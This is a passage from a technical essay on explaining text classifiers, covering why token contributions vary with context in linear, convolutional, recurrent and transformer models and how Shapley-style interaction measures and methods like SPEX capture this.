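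Naive Bayes computes each weight from the n-gram's own frequencies, so "lmao" would have a weight of about zero and "ao" would still push the tweet towards Portuguese. Logistic regression can give "lmao" a weight that offsets "ao", but each weight must then be interpreted together with the others.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated how large such a weight can be. In their model, both features contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only the first feature carries the signal. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

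$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With $s_1^2=0.8$, $s_2^2=0.5$ and $c=0.8$, the ratio is about −1.01, so the uninformative feature's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Attributions from gradients, LIME and interventional Shapley values all reflect this weight.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude that even a linear model cannot be interpreted unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. That conclusion applies to claims about the data, such as "this n-gram is typical of Portuguese", but not to claims about the model, such as "one more occurrence lowers the log odds by 1", which remain correct in every text. The examples also rest on strong assumptions: linear data, only two features, and a suppressor that is completely independent of the class. Wilming and colleagues do not expect perfect independence in real data,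 and "lmao" is surely more common in English. The calculations show that an uninformative n-gram can have a large weight, but not how often this happens in text classifiers.

### Retraining with correlated n-grams

When two n-grams nearly always occur together, many pairs of weights give almost the same predictions, and a new training run might choose a different pair. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general limit on ranking such features by importance. They consider three properties:

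- A faithful ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ more importance.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order.

Suppose training can produce one model that gives $j$ more importance and another that gives $k$ more. A complete and stable ranking must put $j$ and $k$ in the same order for both models, so it cannot be faithful to both.

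The theorem compares different models, not different texts. It also depends on the assumption that training can produce both orders. Caraker and colleagues list exceptions, including a deterministic procedure that always yields the same model. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights is close to this case. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, gives the quantity that training minimises:

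$$\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of text $i$, and $C$ sets the strength of the penalty. For given training texts, exactly one set of weights minimises this quantity, so a new random seed makes almost no difference. The penalty also determines how correlated features share weight. If two words always occurred together and needed a combined weight of −2.4, the penalty would be 1.44 if each had a weight of −1.2, and 2.88 if one had all the weight. This may be why "host" and "nntp", which come from the same header line, have nearly equal weights in ELI5's newsgroup classifier.

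Other linear models are less predictable. The passive–aggressive classifier, which the same audit uses, updates its weights as the training texts arrive, so the order of the texts can affect the weights. fastText starts from random embeddings. Lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. A small change in the data can alter which one it keeps.

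New training data can change the weights of any linear model. For ordinary linear regression on two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, Caraker and colleagues give a lower bound on how much the difference between the two estimated weights varies across samples of $n$ examples:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j-\hat\beta_k)\ge\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the bound 50 times as large, or about 7 times as large in terms of standard deviation. The formula assumes no penalty on the weights; a penalty would reduce the variation.

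Measurements on real data suggest large weights are often fairly stable. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) refitted linear models on 100 random splits of several student datasets, using 80% of the data each time. For the ten largest weights in each model, a weight's sign differed from the sign of its average across splits in at most 4% of splits. But any two training sets share most of their examples, so entirely new samples would probably produce more variation. The datasets are also tables with far fewer features than a typical n-gram model has.

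Caraker and colleagues also tested text, but with boosted decision trees, which are not linear. They trained 50 models on the TF-IDF values of 1,000 words from newsgroup posts. The word with the highest attribution was unstable across models in 60% of posts, but only two pairs of words exceeded the study's 10% threshold for changing places in the overall ranking. Caraker and colleagues explain this by the weak correlation between most words. The least stable pair was "eternal" and "hell", with a correlation of 0.37. Character n-grams overlap much more than words do, since every "mao" contains "ma" and "ao", so their individual weights are probably less stable.

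The sum of correlated weights is steadier. In the same regression setting, the variance of $\hat\beta_j+\hat\beta_k$ is $2\sigma^2/(n(1+\rho))$, which falls as the correlation rises. So for the newsgroup classifier, new data will probably change the combined weight of the three words in "nntp-posting-host" less than it changes how that weight is divided among them.

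## What in a neural network makes a character's contribution depend on its surroundings?

The last layer of a neural text model is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so any change in the contribution of "ao" between texts must come from the hidden layers. These layers vary a lot between architectures, and the simplest architecture adds only one step to a linear model.

### One non-linear step after a sum

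Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2016), in *CHARAGRAM*, gave each character n-gram a vector instead of a single weight. Their model adds up the vectors of all the n-grams in a text and applies a function $h$ to each number in the total. With a linear output layer on top, it becomes a classifier:

$$F(x)=v_0+\sum_k v_k\,h(z_k),\qquad z_k=b_k+\sum_j x_jW_{jk}$$

Here $x_j$ is the count of n-gram $j$ and $W_{jk}$ is the $k$-th number in its vector. The gradient with respect to that count is

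$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}=\sum_k v_k\,h'(z_k)\,W_{jk}$$

The $v_k$ and $W_{jk}$ are constants, but $h'(z_k)$ is the slope of $h$ at the total $z_k$, and every n-gram in the text contributes to that total. A common choice for $h$ is tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards −1 and 1. Its slope is 1 at zero and about 0.07 at 2.

Suppose "ao" adds 1 to a total. If the rest of the text has brought the total to 0, tanh rises by 0.76. If the rest has brought it to 2, tanh rises by 0.03. With a single total this is no worse than the probability scale, since undoing the tanh gives back a sum with fixed weights. With two totals that remedy fails. Let the output be $\tanh(z_1)-\tanh(z_2)$, and let "ao" add 1 to both:

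| Rest of the text | $z_1$ before "ao" | $z_2$ before "ao" | Change in output from "ao" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Text B | 2 | 0 | −0.73 |

The same bigram counts for the class in one text and against it in the other. Rescaling the output can't remove this difference, because any rescaling that preserves the order of outputs also preserves the signs of the bigram's contributions.

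It is unclear how much this non-linearity contributes to the model's success. For word similarity, Wieting and colleagues tuned the choice between tanh and a linear $h$, and a linear $h$ leaves the vector additive. Some of the model's sensitivity to context comes from n-grams that span two words. In Charagram, the nearest word to "not able" was "unable", whereas in a model that averages word vectors it was "not". A linear classifier with the same n-grams could also treat "not able" differently from "able".

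### Max-pooling

A convolutional network uses filters, small sets of weights that slide along the text and score every window of a few characters. Similar strings can get similar scores, whereas in Charagram an n-gram must match exactly to have any effect. Max-pooling then keeps only each filter's highest score.

Suppose a filter scores "ao" at 2, "ão" at 3 and every other bigram at 0. In the text "lmao", the max-pooled score is 2, and deleting "ao" would reduce it to 0. In "lmao não", the pooled score is 3 with or without "ao", so "ao" contributes nothing through this filter. Repeating "lmao" would not raise the score either. Gradient-based attributions follow the same pattern, because the gradient through the filter is zero for every character outside the highest-scoring window.

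A window that doesn't produce the highest value for one filter may do so for another. The convolutional network that Wieting and his co-authors compared with Charagram has 525 filters, each of which pools over the whole text, so at most 525 windows can influence its output, however long the text is.

The network of Zhang and colleagues pools more locally. It keeps the highest of three neighbouring scores, three times over six convolutional layers, which reduces the original 1,014 characters to 34 positions. The layer sizes imply that each position depends on 123 consecutive characters. Three fully connected layers then combine the 34 positions, with the function $\max(0,z)$ in between. Pooling therefore makes a character's effect depend first on its immediate neighbours and then on a stretch about the length of a sentence. In the fully connected layers, its effect can depend on anything in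 the text, for the same reason as in Charagram.

### Recurrent gates

A recurrent network processes a text one character or word at a time and carries a memory forward. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), gates control what enters the memory and what stays there. A gate, as *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) explains, takes the current input and the network's previous state and returns numbers between 0 and 1. For one number in the memory, the update is

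$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,m_t$$

where $m_t$ is the new content from token $t$, the input gate $i_t$ determines how much of it enters, and the forget gate $f_t$ determines how much of the old memory survives. Starting from an empty memory and applying the update $T$ times gives

$$c_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(i_t\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}f_s\Big)m_t$$

The final memory is a weighted sum with one term per token, much like a linear model. But the weight of token $t$ includes both its input gate, which depends on the text before it, and the forget gates of all later tokens.

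Suppose "good" puts 2 into the memory and three more words follow. If each has a forget gate of 0.9, then $2\times0.9^3\approx1.46$ is left at the end. If one of the three is "but", with a forget gate of 0.1, only 0.16 is left. If the gates were constants, the final memory would be a sum of contributions, each depending only on the word and its distance from the end.

In a standard LSTM, the new content $m_t$ also depends on the previous state. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, removed that dependence, so that a word supplied the same content in every text and the context could act only through the gates. The simplified network performed as well as the full one in most settings, so a recurrent network can often work well with fixed word contents if the weights on them vary with context.

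### Attention

Transformers such as BERT mix information between tokens by attention. The network gives every token $j$ a value $v_j$ and a positive unnormalised weight $u_j$, and computes the weighted average

$$F=\sum_j\alpha_jv_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{u_j}{\sum_k u_k}$$

In a transformer, the $u_j$ are exponentials of scores, and the step from scores to the $\alpha_j$ is called softmax. Because the $\alpha_j$ always sum to 1, each new token reduces the weight of the others.

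Suppose "good" has value 2 and unnormalised weight 1, "the" has value 0 and weight 1, and "awful" has value −3 and weight 3.

| Text | Share of "good" | Term for "good" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| good the | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| good awful | 1/4 | 0.5 | −1.75 |

The value and the unnormalised weight of "good" are the same in all three texts, yet its term falls from 2 to 0.5. "The" halves the output even though its value is zero. In a linear model over counts, a word with zero weight would not change the output.

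The term is also a poor guide to what would happen if "good" were absent. Deleting it from "good awful" lowers the output from −1.75 to −3, an effect of 1.25 instead of 0.5. To get the general rule, write the full output as a mixture of token $i$ and the output without it, $F=\alpha_iv_i+(1-\alpha_i)F_{\text{without}}$, and rearrange:

$$F-F_{\text{without}}=\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(v_i-F)$$

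In an averaging model, the sign of a token's contribution depends on whether its value is above or below the output for the whole text. If we add the word "superb" to the example, with a value of 5 and a weight of 1, the text "superb" has an output of 5 and "superb good" has an output of 3.5. Adding "good" now lowers the output, even though it is mild praise.

The example holds constant some things that vary in a real transformer, where a token's unnormalised weight depends on which position is attending to it and, from the second layer onwards, each value combines information from several tokens.

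Some newer language models use linear attention, which drops the softmax to save computation. *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) attributes part of their weakness to the loss of competition between tokens. Restoring competition in three such models raised their average accuracy on short reasoning tests by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. These small gains suggest that competition is useful to the model, even though it prevents tokens from having fixed weights.

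### A proof that transformers are not additive

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a transformer of a certain kind cannot be an additive model, whatever its parameters. Their additive model is more general than a linear one, since a token's weight may also depend on its position $i$:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(t_i)$$

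The proof considers a text that consists of one token repeated $k$ times, such as "perfect perfect perfect", and follows it through a transformer with one layer:

1. All $k$ copies have the same embedding, so the network computes the same attention score and the same value vector $v$ for each of them.
2. Softmax turns $k$ equal scores into $k$ weights of $1/k$.
3. The weighted average is $k\times\frac1k\times v=v$, whatever $k$ is.
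4. The rest of the network receives only the token's own embedding and this average. Neither depends on $k$, so the log odds are the same for one copy as for ten.

In an additive model, by contrast, adding the $k$-th copy of a token must change the output by $w_k$, the token's weight at position $k$. A transformer cannot meet this requirement if any token has a non-zero weight at a position after the first. The only additive functions it can represent are therefore constants and functions of the first token alone.

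Adding attention heads does not help, because each head returns an average that is independent of $k$. Adding layers does not help either, because after the first layer every position holds the same vector regardless of $k$, so the second layer starts in the same situation as the first. In a decoder such as GPT-2, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the $i$-th copy has $i$ weights of $1/i$, which also sum to 1.

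If each token added the same amount to the log odds in every text, the model would be additive. Transformers aren't additive except in trivial cases, so the contribution of at least some tokens must change with context.

### A test on data that really are linear

Leemann and colleagues then checked whether trained networks learn a linear rule when the data follow one. They built artificial reviews from ten words. "Good", "best" and "perfect" had weights of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5, "ok", "bad" and "worst" had the corresponding negative weights, and "the", "we", "movie" and "watch" had weights of zero. Each review contained 15 words on average, drawn independently. The sum of a review's weights gave the log odds of a positive label, and they drew the label at random with the corresponding probability. Each word therefore added the same amount to the log odds whatever words surrounded it.

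They trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 with different numbers of layers on such reviews, along with fully connected networks, which have no attention. The test texts repeated "perfect" a growing number of times, so the correct log odds were 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and so on. The fully connected networks' outputs followed these values with some error. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, and adding layers made no difference.

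A few scores from a four-layer BERT show the pattern in miniature:

| Text | Sum of the true weights | BERT's score |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| worst | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0 | 0.0 |

Adding "perfect" after "perfect" leaves BERT's score unchanged, but adding it after "worst" raises the score by 2.6. A linear model cannot reproduce this, even if its weights depend on position. Based on the first two rows, its weight for "perfect" in second place would be 0, so "worst perfect" would score −2.6, the same as "worst" alone.

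The correct value for each copy of the repeated word "perfect" is 1.5, whatever the length of the text. For BERT and GPT-2, SHAP gave each copy too much in short texts and too little in long ones, as one would expect when a nearly constant total is divided among more copies. A user trying to recover the true weight of "perfect" from these SHAP values would get a different answer from each text.

The networks in this test had almost certainly never seen a text like "perfect perfect perfect", because only one word in 20 in the training reviews was "perfect" and very short reviews were rare. The test therefore gives limited evidence about ordinary texts. The networks might have behaved more like linear models on reviews similar to those they trained on.

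The same paper contains some evidence that they did. It fitted a linear model over word counts to the transformers' outputs on 10,000 fresh reviews from the same source, with a mean squared error between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the architecture and the number of layers. The published weights and word frequencies imply that the true log odds have a variance of about 5.6 across such reviews. If the networks' outputs varied by a similar amount, fixed weights accounted for roughly 90% or more of the variation. The paper's proposed alternative, a surrogate model with two scores per word, had a smaller error in every case. The networks therefore did depart from linearity, but much less on typical reviews than on repeated words.

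A plain average of the single-word scores is enough to explain the BERT scores in the table. It would give 2.5 for "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst worst" and −0.05 for "worst perfect", all within 0.1 of BERT's actual scores. The five texts therefore do not show BERT giving some words more attention than others.

### How far the proof reaches

Unlike the transformer in the proof, most transformers used in practice represent word order. BERT also puts a special classification token in front of every text and makes its prediction from that position.

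The appendix to the proof deals with the classification token in a sentence, treating it "just as a standard token". But with a distinct token in front, the text no longer consists of identical tokens, and the third step of the proof fails. Give the extra token a value of 0 and an unnormalised weight of 1. The output for $k$ copies of "good" is then

$$\frac{0+2k}{1+k}$$

which is 1 for one copy, 1.33 for two and 1.5 for three. This is still not a straight line, but it does depend on $k$, and later layers can make use of that. The extra token's own share of the attention is $1/(k+1)$, which reveals the length of the text.

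Several studies of counting rely on this property. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) constructs an attention layer that weights all tokens equally and returns count/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 1), where n is the text length. Dividing the first by the second recovers the count. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that, given a start token, the first layer of a decoder can compute every token's position without positional embeddings.

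Trained networks do learn this trick. In *Contextual Counting* (2024), a model without positional information used the attention on its start token to keep count. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer networks to report how often each token occurs in a sequence of ten, drawn from an alphabet of 32. With a start token, the best network with only two hidden units reached 99.9% accuracy. Without one, softmax networks came close to 100% only when they had more hidden units than the alphabet had tokens. Behrens and colleagues explain the difference as the proof does: when the weights sum to 1, a feature shared by all tokens gets the same total weight in every text, so it carries no information about how many tokens there are.

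The same construction would work for a linear text model. Attention can supply the sum of the word weights divided by $n+1$, the extra token can supply $1/(n+1)$, and the feed-forward layer that follows only has to divide the first by the second. A wide enough layer can do this for texts up to some maximum length, so the strict impossibility does not extend to BERT as people use it. In experiments, however, BERT did not learn this solution during training, even though the classification token was present.

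Positional embeddings could, in theory, give a network another way to represent a linear model, because the position of the last token gives the text's length. Leemann and his co-authors accept this but argue that it makes no difference in practice. They say the feed-forward layer would have to undo the softmax for every possible text. The number of texts grows exponentially with length and far exceeds the number of input–output pairs a layer of BERT's size can store.

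This argument seems too strong. A layer would need that much capacity to memorise an unrelated answer for each text, but multiplying an average by a length is the same operation for every text. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, analysed a closely related task, recovering a raw count from a softmax average. They proved that the feed-forward layer must grow in proportion to the length of the text. They conclude that a network of fixed size cannot count this way in arbitrarily long texts, but proportional growth is far slower than exponential growth. BERT's feed-forward layers have 3,072 hidden units, so they may well be large enough for texts of a few hundred tokens.

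*Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) proves that transformers with positional encodings can approximate any continuous function of a fixed-length sequence, including a linear model, as closely as desired. This kind of theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, notes that transformers may need to be excessively large to approximate even smooth functions in the worst case.

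The type of positional information matters too. BERT and GPT-2 assign an embedding to each absolute position. Other models, including T5 and Transformer-XL, add information about the distance between two tokens to the attention scores. *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that the repetition argument still holds for this second approach. Distances can shift weight from one copy to another, but the weights still sum to 1 and the copies still have identical values, so the average is unchanged. The paper removes this limit by multiplying the softmax weights by additional learned numbers, so that they need not sum to 1. Removing the division from softmax would also work in theory, but it makes training unstable.

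In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a weaker version of the repetition result that allows for positional information, provided that its influence fades with distance. Repeating the last token of a text changes the decoder's final representation less and less as the text gets longer. In a linear model, the extra token would add its full weight at any length. However, the theorem describes a limit and does not give the size of the change in a tweet or a review.

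### Neural models that remain additive

Both the proof and the failure in the repetition test depend on comparing texts of different lengths. fastText would also fail the test, because averaging gives "perfect" and "perfect perfect" the same output. But fastText is additive at any fixed length, and the only adjustment needed between lengths is for the number of words.

A transformer can act as a plain average if it gives all tokens equal attention and its later layers are linear over the range of inputs that occur. Ordinary training does not enforce these conditions. Attention weights, unlike those in a plain average, can depend on which words are present. In "good awful", "awful" gets three quarters of the weight, where an average would give it half. A test for this dependence has to replace one neighbour with another while keeping the length constant, for example by comparing "good the"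 with "good awful", because repeating a word cannot detect it.

Charagram with a linear $h$ and a linear output layer is additive in n-gram counts for texts of any length, because it sums its n-gram vectors without dividing the total. But Wieting and his co-authors compared text vectors by cosine similarity, which divides by the vectors' magnitudes, so even the linear version would not have given each n-gram a fixed effect on their similarity scores.

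A convolutional network can also be additive over n-grams if it adds up each filter's scores instead of keeping the highest. Suppose each filter covers three characters and applies $\max(0,z)$ to its score, and a linear layer takes the sums as input. The output is a constant plus one term for each window, and the term for "mao" is the same wherever "mao" occurs. The network is therefore a linear model over character trigrams, with weights that come from the filters. A single character still has no fixed contribution, as in any n-gram model.

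## How do interactions between features explain the difference?

Pooling, gates and attention all make the effect of one token depend on other tokens. Game theory has a general measure of this dependence, called the interaction. It applies to any classifier because it is computed from the classifier's outputs alone.

### Defining an interaction

Take one text, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ stay in place and a neutral placeholder replaces all the others. The interaction of a set of features $T$ is

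$$I(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

The sum starts with the output for $T$ itself, subtracts the outputs for all subsets with one feature fewer, adds back those with two fewer, and so on. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform. For a single feature it gives $v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$, the effect of the feature on its own. For a pair it gives

$$I(\{i,j\})=v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\emptyset)$$

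which is the effect of the two together minus the sum of their separate effects.

Adding up the interactions of all the subsets of $S$, including the empty one, gives back $v(S)$. When feature $i$ joins $S$, the only new terms are those that contain $i$:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=I(\{i\})+\sum_{\emptyset\neq L\subseteq S}I(L\cup\{i\})$$

The left-hand side is the contribution of feature $i$ in the context $S$. It is the same in every context exactly when all interactions between $i$ and other features are zero. If they are zero, only $I(\{i\})$ remains. Conversely, suppose the contribution never changes. With $S=\{j\}$, the sum has one term, so $I(\{i,j\})$ must be zero. With $S=\{j,k\}$, the pair interactions are already known to be zero, so $I(\{i,j,k\})$ must be zero too. The same argument works for larger sets.

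So far this covers only one text and its masked copies. If every text uses the same placeholder, $I(\{i\})$ depends only on feature $i$'s own value. A model without interactions in any text is then additive, meaning that it is a constant plus one term per feature. Conversely, an additive model has no interactions, whatever the placeholder, because its terms cancel in the formula for $I(T)$ whenever $T$ has two or more features.

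### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment model gives these outputs for the phrase "not good". The last column shows a second, linear model with a weight of −1 for "not" and 0 for "good".

| Words kept | Model with an interaction | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | −1 |
| good | 1 | 0 |
| not good | −1 | −1 |

In the first model, "good" contributes +1 on its own and −1 after "not". The interaction between the two words is $-1-0-1+0=-2$, which is the second contribution minus the first.

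The Shapley value averages a word's contribution over the two possible orders. "Good" adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its value is 0. "Not" adds 0 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, so its value is −1. The linear model has the same Shapley values, but its output doesn't depend on "good", while the other model's does. A user therefore can't tell from the 0 whether a model's output depends on the word.

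The reason is that a Shapley value contains an equal share of every interaction the feature belongs to:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

For "good" this is $1+(-2)/2=0$. A single number can therefore hide a change of sign.

Masking one word at a time still gives scores that depend on the word's neighbours. In "not good", masking "good" raises the output from −1 to 0, so "good" scores −1, even though the model treats the word as praise elsewhere. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect for "not interesting" and proposes scoring words and phrases separately. To score a word apart from its neighbours, the method replaces the neighbours with words sampled from a language model, masks the word in each version, and averages the changes in output. If one sample in ten put "not" before "good" and the other neighbours had no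 effect, "good" would score $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8$. This score depends much less on the original neighbours, but the model still treats "good" differently after "not".

Another approach keeps the ordinary attribution and breaks it into parts. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) measures how much the presence of one token changes the attribution of another. The Shapley value of "good" is 1 when "not" is masked and 0 when "not" is present. The method would therefore split the score of 0 into 1 from "good" itself and −1 from the influence of "not".

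Methods also differ in how they divide an interaction. Baniecki and his co-authors compare them on the function $x_1+x_1x_2^2$, where the second term is the interaction. With $x_1=1$, $x_2=2$ and a baseline of zeros, the output is 5, of which the interaction makes up 4:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.33 | 2.67 | 5 |
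| Gradient times input | 5 | 8 | 13 |

All three give $x_1$ the 1 that it contributes alone. They disagree only about the 4.

### N-grams as stored interactions

A linear model can also compute the "not good" function if it has a feature for the bigram "not good". With weights of 1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for the bigram, its outputs for the four cases are 0, 0, 1 and −1, as required. Whether the model is context-dependent therefore depends on whether scores are assigned to words or to n-grams. All three features have fixed weights, but if each word gets a single score, the contribution of "good" changes when it follows "not".

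The same is true of characters. The earlier example used invented bigram weights for "lmao", 0.1 for "ma" and 1.2 for "ao". If characters are masked with a symbol that occurs in no n-gram, a bigram counts only when both its characters remain. The interaction of "m" and "a" is therefore 0.1, that of "a" and "o" is 1.2, and all others are zero. The Shapley value of "a" is half the sum of these two interactions, or 0.65, which is also its score when each bigram's weight is divided equally between its characters.

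In a linear n-gram model, characters can interact only within the same window of $n$, and each n-gram contributes the same interaction wherever it occurs. In a word-level model, for example, the bigram "not good" has no effect on "not very good", which needs another feature with its own weight. The number of possible features also grows quickly with the length of the window. An alphabet of 70 characters gives 4,900 possible bigrams and about 24 million possible four-character strings. A neural network computes interactions from shared parameters instead of listing them as separate features, so distant tokens can interact, and the strength of the interaction between two tokens can depend on a third.

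A linear model's scores can vary with context when it uses presence-only counts or when scores are measured on the probability scale, and both also create interactions by this definition. If "ao" has a presence-only weight of 2, two occurrences of it have an interaction of $2-2-2+0=-2$. Two n-grams with weights of 1 have no interaction on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale, starting from 0.5, their interaction is $0.881-0.731-0.731+0.5=-0.081$.

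### From Shapley values to additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended this algebra from single texts or data points to whole functions. Any function of $d$ features is a sum of terms, some of which may depend on several features at once:

$$f(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}}f_S(x_S)$$

A function can be split like this in many ways. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that each rule for filling in missing features corresponds to exactly one split, provided $v(S)$ depends only on the values of the features in $S$. The terms of the split are the interactions $I(S)$, now written as functions of the feature values.

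Therefore, if $f$ is additive, meaning it has only one-feature terms, the interventional Shapley value of feature $i$ is that feature's term minus its average, even when the features are correlated. For conditional Shapley values, this result requires independent features. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models is the special case where each term is a straight line.

Bordt and von Luxburg illustrated this on survey data. For an additive model, the approximate Shapley values of one feature lay almost exactly on the model's own curve for that feature. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is not additive, the Shapley values for age were scattered vertically around a curve, because people of the same age received different scores depending on their other features. The scatter shrank as the explanation gave separate scores to larger groups of features, and disappeared once every group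 had its own score.

More interaction did not always mean better predictions. The nearest-neighbour classifiers relied on a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than additive models. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive model. The data tables were small enough to evaluate all $2^d$ subsets of features, but interactions among many features were still hard to measure. On an artificial checkerboard function, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-feature one, because a precise estimate would have taken too many samples.

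### Finding interactions in language models

A 20-word text can be masked in about a million ways, so computing every interaction in a film review is infeasible. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) presents a search method that works if only a few interactions are large. In one example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word one score credit "never" and "fails" individually with positive sentiment, whereas SPEX credits the pair.

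SPEX does not estimate the interactions $I(T)$ directly. An interaction of five words is an alternating sum of 32 outputs, so small irregularities in the outputs can build up. SPEX instead estimates Fourier coefficients, which contain the same information but average over all the masked copies:

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

The method uses an error-correcting code, a tool from digital communications, to choose which words to mask. Each large coefficient then produces a recognisable pattern of sign changes in the outputs, and a decoder uses this pattern to identify the words involved. In the experiments, the code was set up for groups of up to about five words.

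Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, using the logit for "positive" as the output. They made 10,000 randomly masked copies of each review and measured an explanation's fidelity by R², the share of the variation in output across those copies that the explanation predicts. The second column below is for a linear explanation with one weight per word, which they fitted separately to each review.

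| Words in review | R², one weight per word | R², SPEX | Coefficients in SPEX | Model calls for SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 | 16,000–22,000 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 150 | 22,000–28,000 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 114 | 31,000–35,000 |
| 512–1,013 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 86 | 39,000–43,000 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 | about 43,000 |

Within a single review, fixed word weights accounted for well over half of DistilBERT's behaviour under masking. Much of the rest came from pairs of words, at least in short reviews. An explanation with weights for words and pairs had an R² of 0.96 for the shortest reviews and 0.90 for those of 32 to 63 words. In the longest reviews, SPEX left 29% of the variation unexplained. The remainder could be many small interactions, or large ones that the search missed.

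Ordinary SHAP values poorly predicted the model's outputs when words were masked. Their R² was 0.62 for the shortest reviews but below zero for reviews of 32 words or more, where guessing the average output would have been more accurate. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict the output when words are removed.

Interactions mattered more in question answering. On questions that require combining facts, each about 8 to 15 sentences from Wikipedia articles, one weight per sentence gave an R² of only 0.38 for a small Llama model, while SPEX reached 0.87.

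The main drawback of SPEX is that it needs many model calls. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using a regularity in the interactions. When a group of words had one of the largest coefficients, the groups formed by removing one word from it also had coefficients among the largest more than 80% of the time. Decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the previous ones, are good at learning such nested patterns. ProxySPEX therefore trains trees to predict the language model's output on masked texts and extracts the interactions from the trees. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full set.

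The same experiments help explain why linear explanations fall short. As Butler and colleagues increased the number of model calls, the linear fit stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve, so the linear fit was limited by its form rather than a lack of data. However, the trees in ProxySPEX do less well when a large interaction comes without its smaller parts.

ProxySHAP, the successor to ProxySPEX, had lower errors across 54 datasets. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) also adds a correction for the difference between the trees and the real model, but recommends it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For groups of up to $k$ features out of $n$, the correction needs far more than $n^{k-1}$ model calls. For triples in a 300-word review, that means far more than 90,000 calls, so in practice such estimates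 depend on how well the trees imitate the model.

### How few interactions are there?

Two studies report that a prompt typically produces only 50 to 150 interactions in a large language model. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the interactions of different models on the same prompts. Interactions shared by two models involved fewer words and mostly pushed towards the predicted token, while those found in only one model involved more words and had positive and negative effects that largely cancelled out. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked interactions in language models during fine-tuning. About the first 1,000 steps mostly removed interactions whose effects cancelled out, and longer training added new ones.

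Both studies cite as support the fact that the interactions reproduce the model's output on every masked copy of the prompt. The complete set of interactions does this for any function. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) states the result for all $2^n$ masked inputs, and it follows from the definition of $I(T)$ alone. The empirical finding is that a small number of interactions approximately reproduces these outputs.

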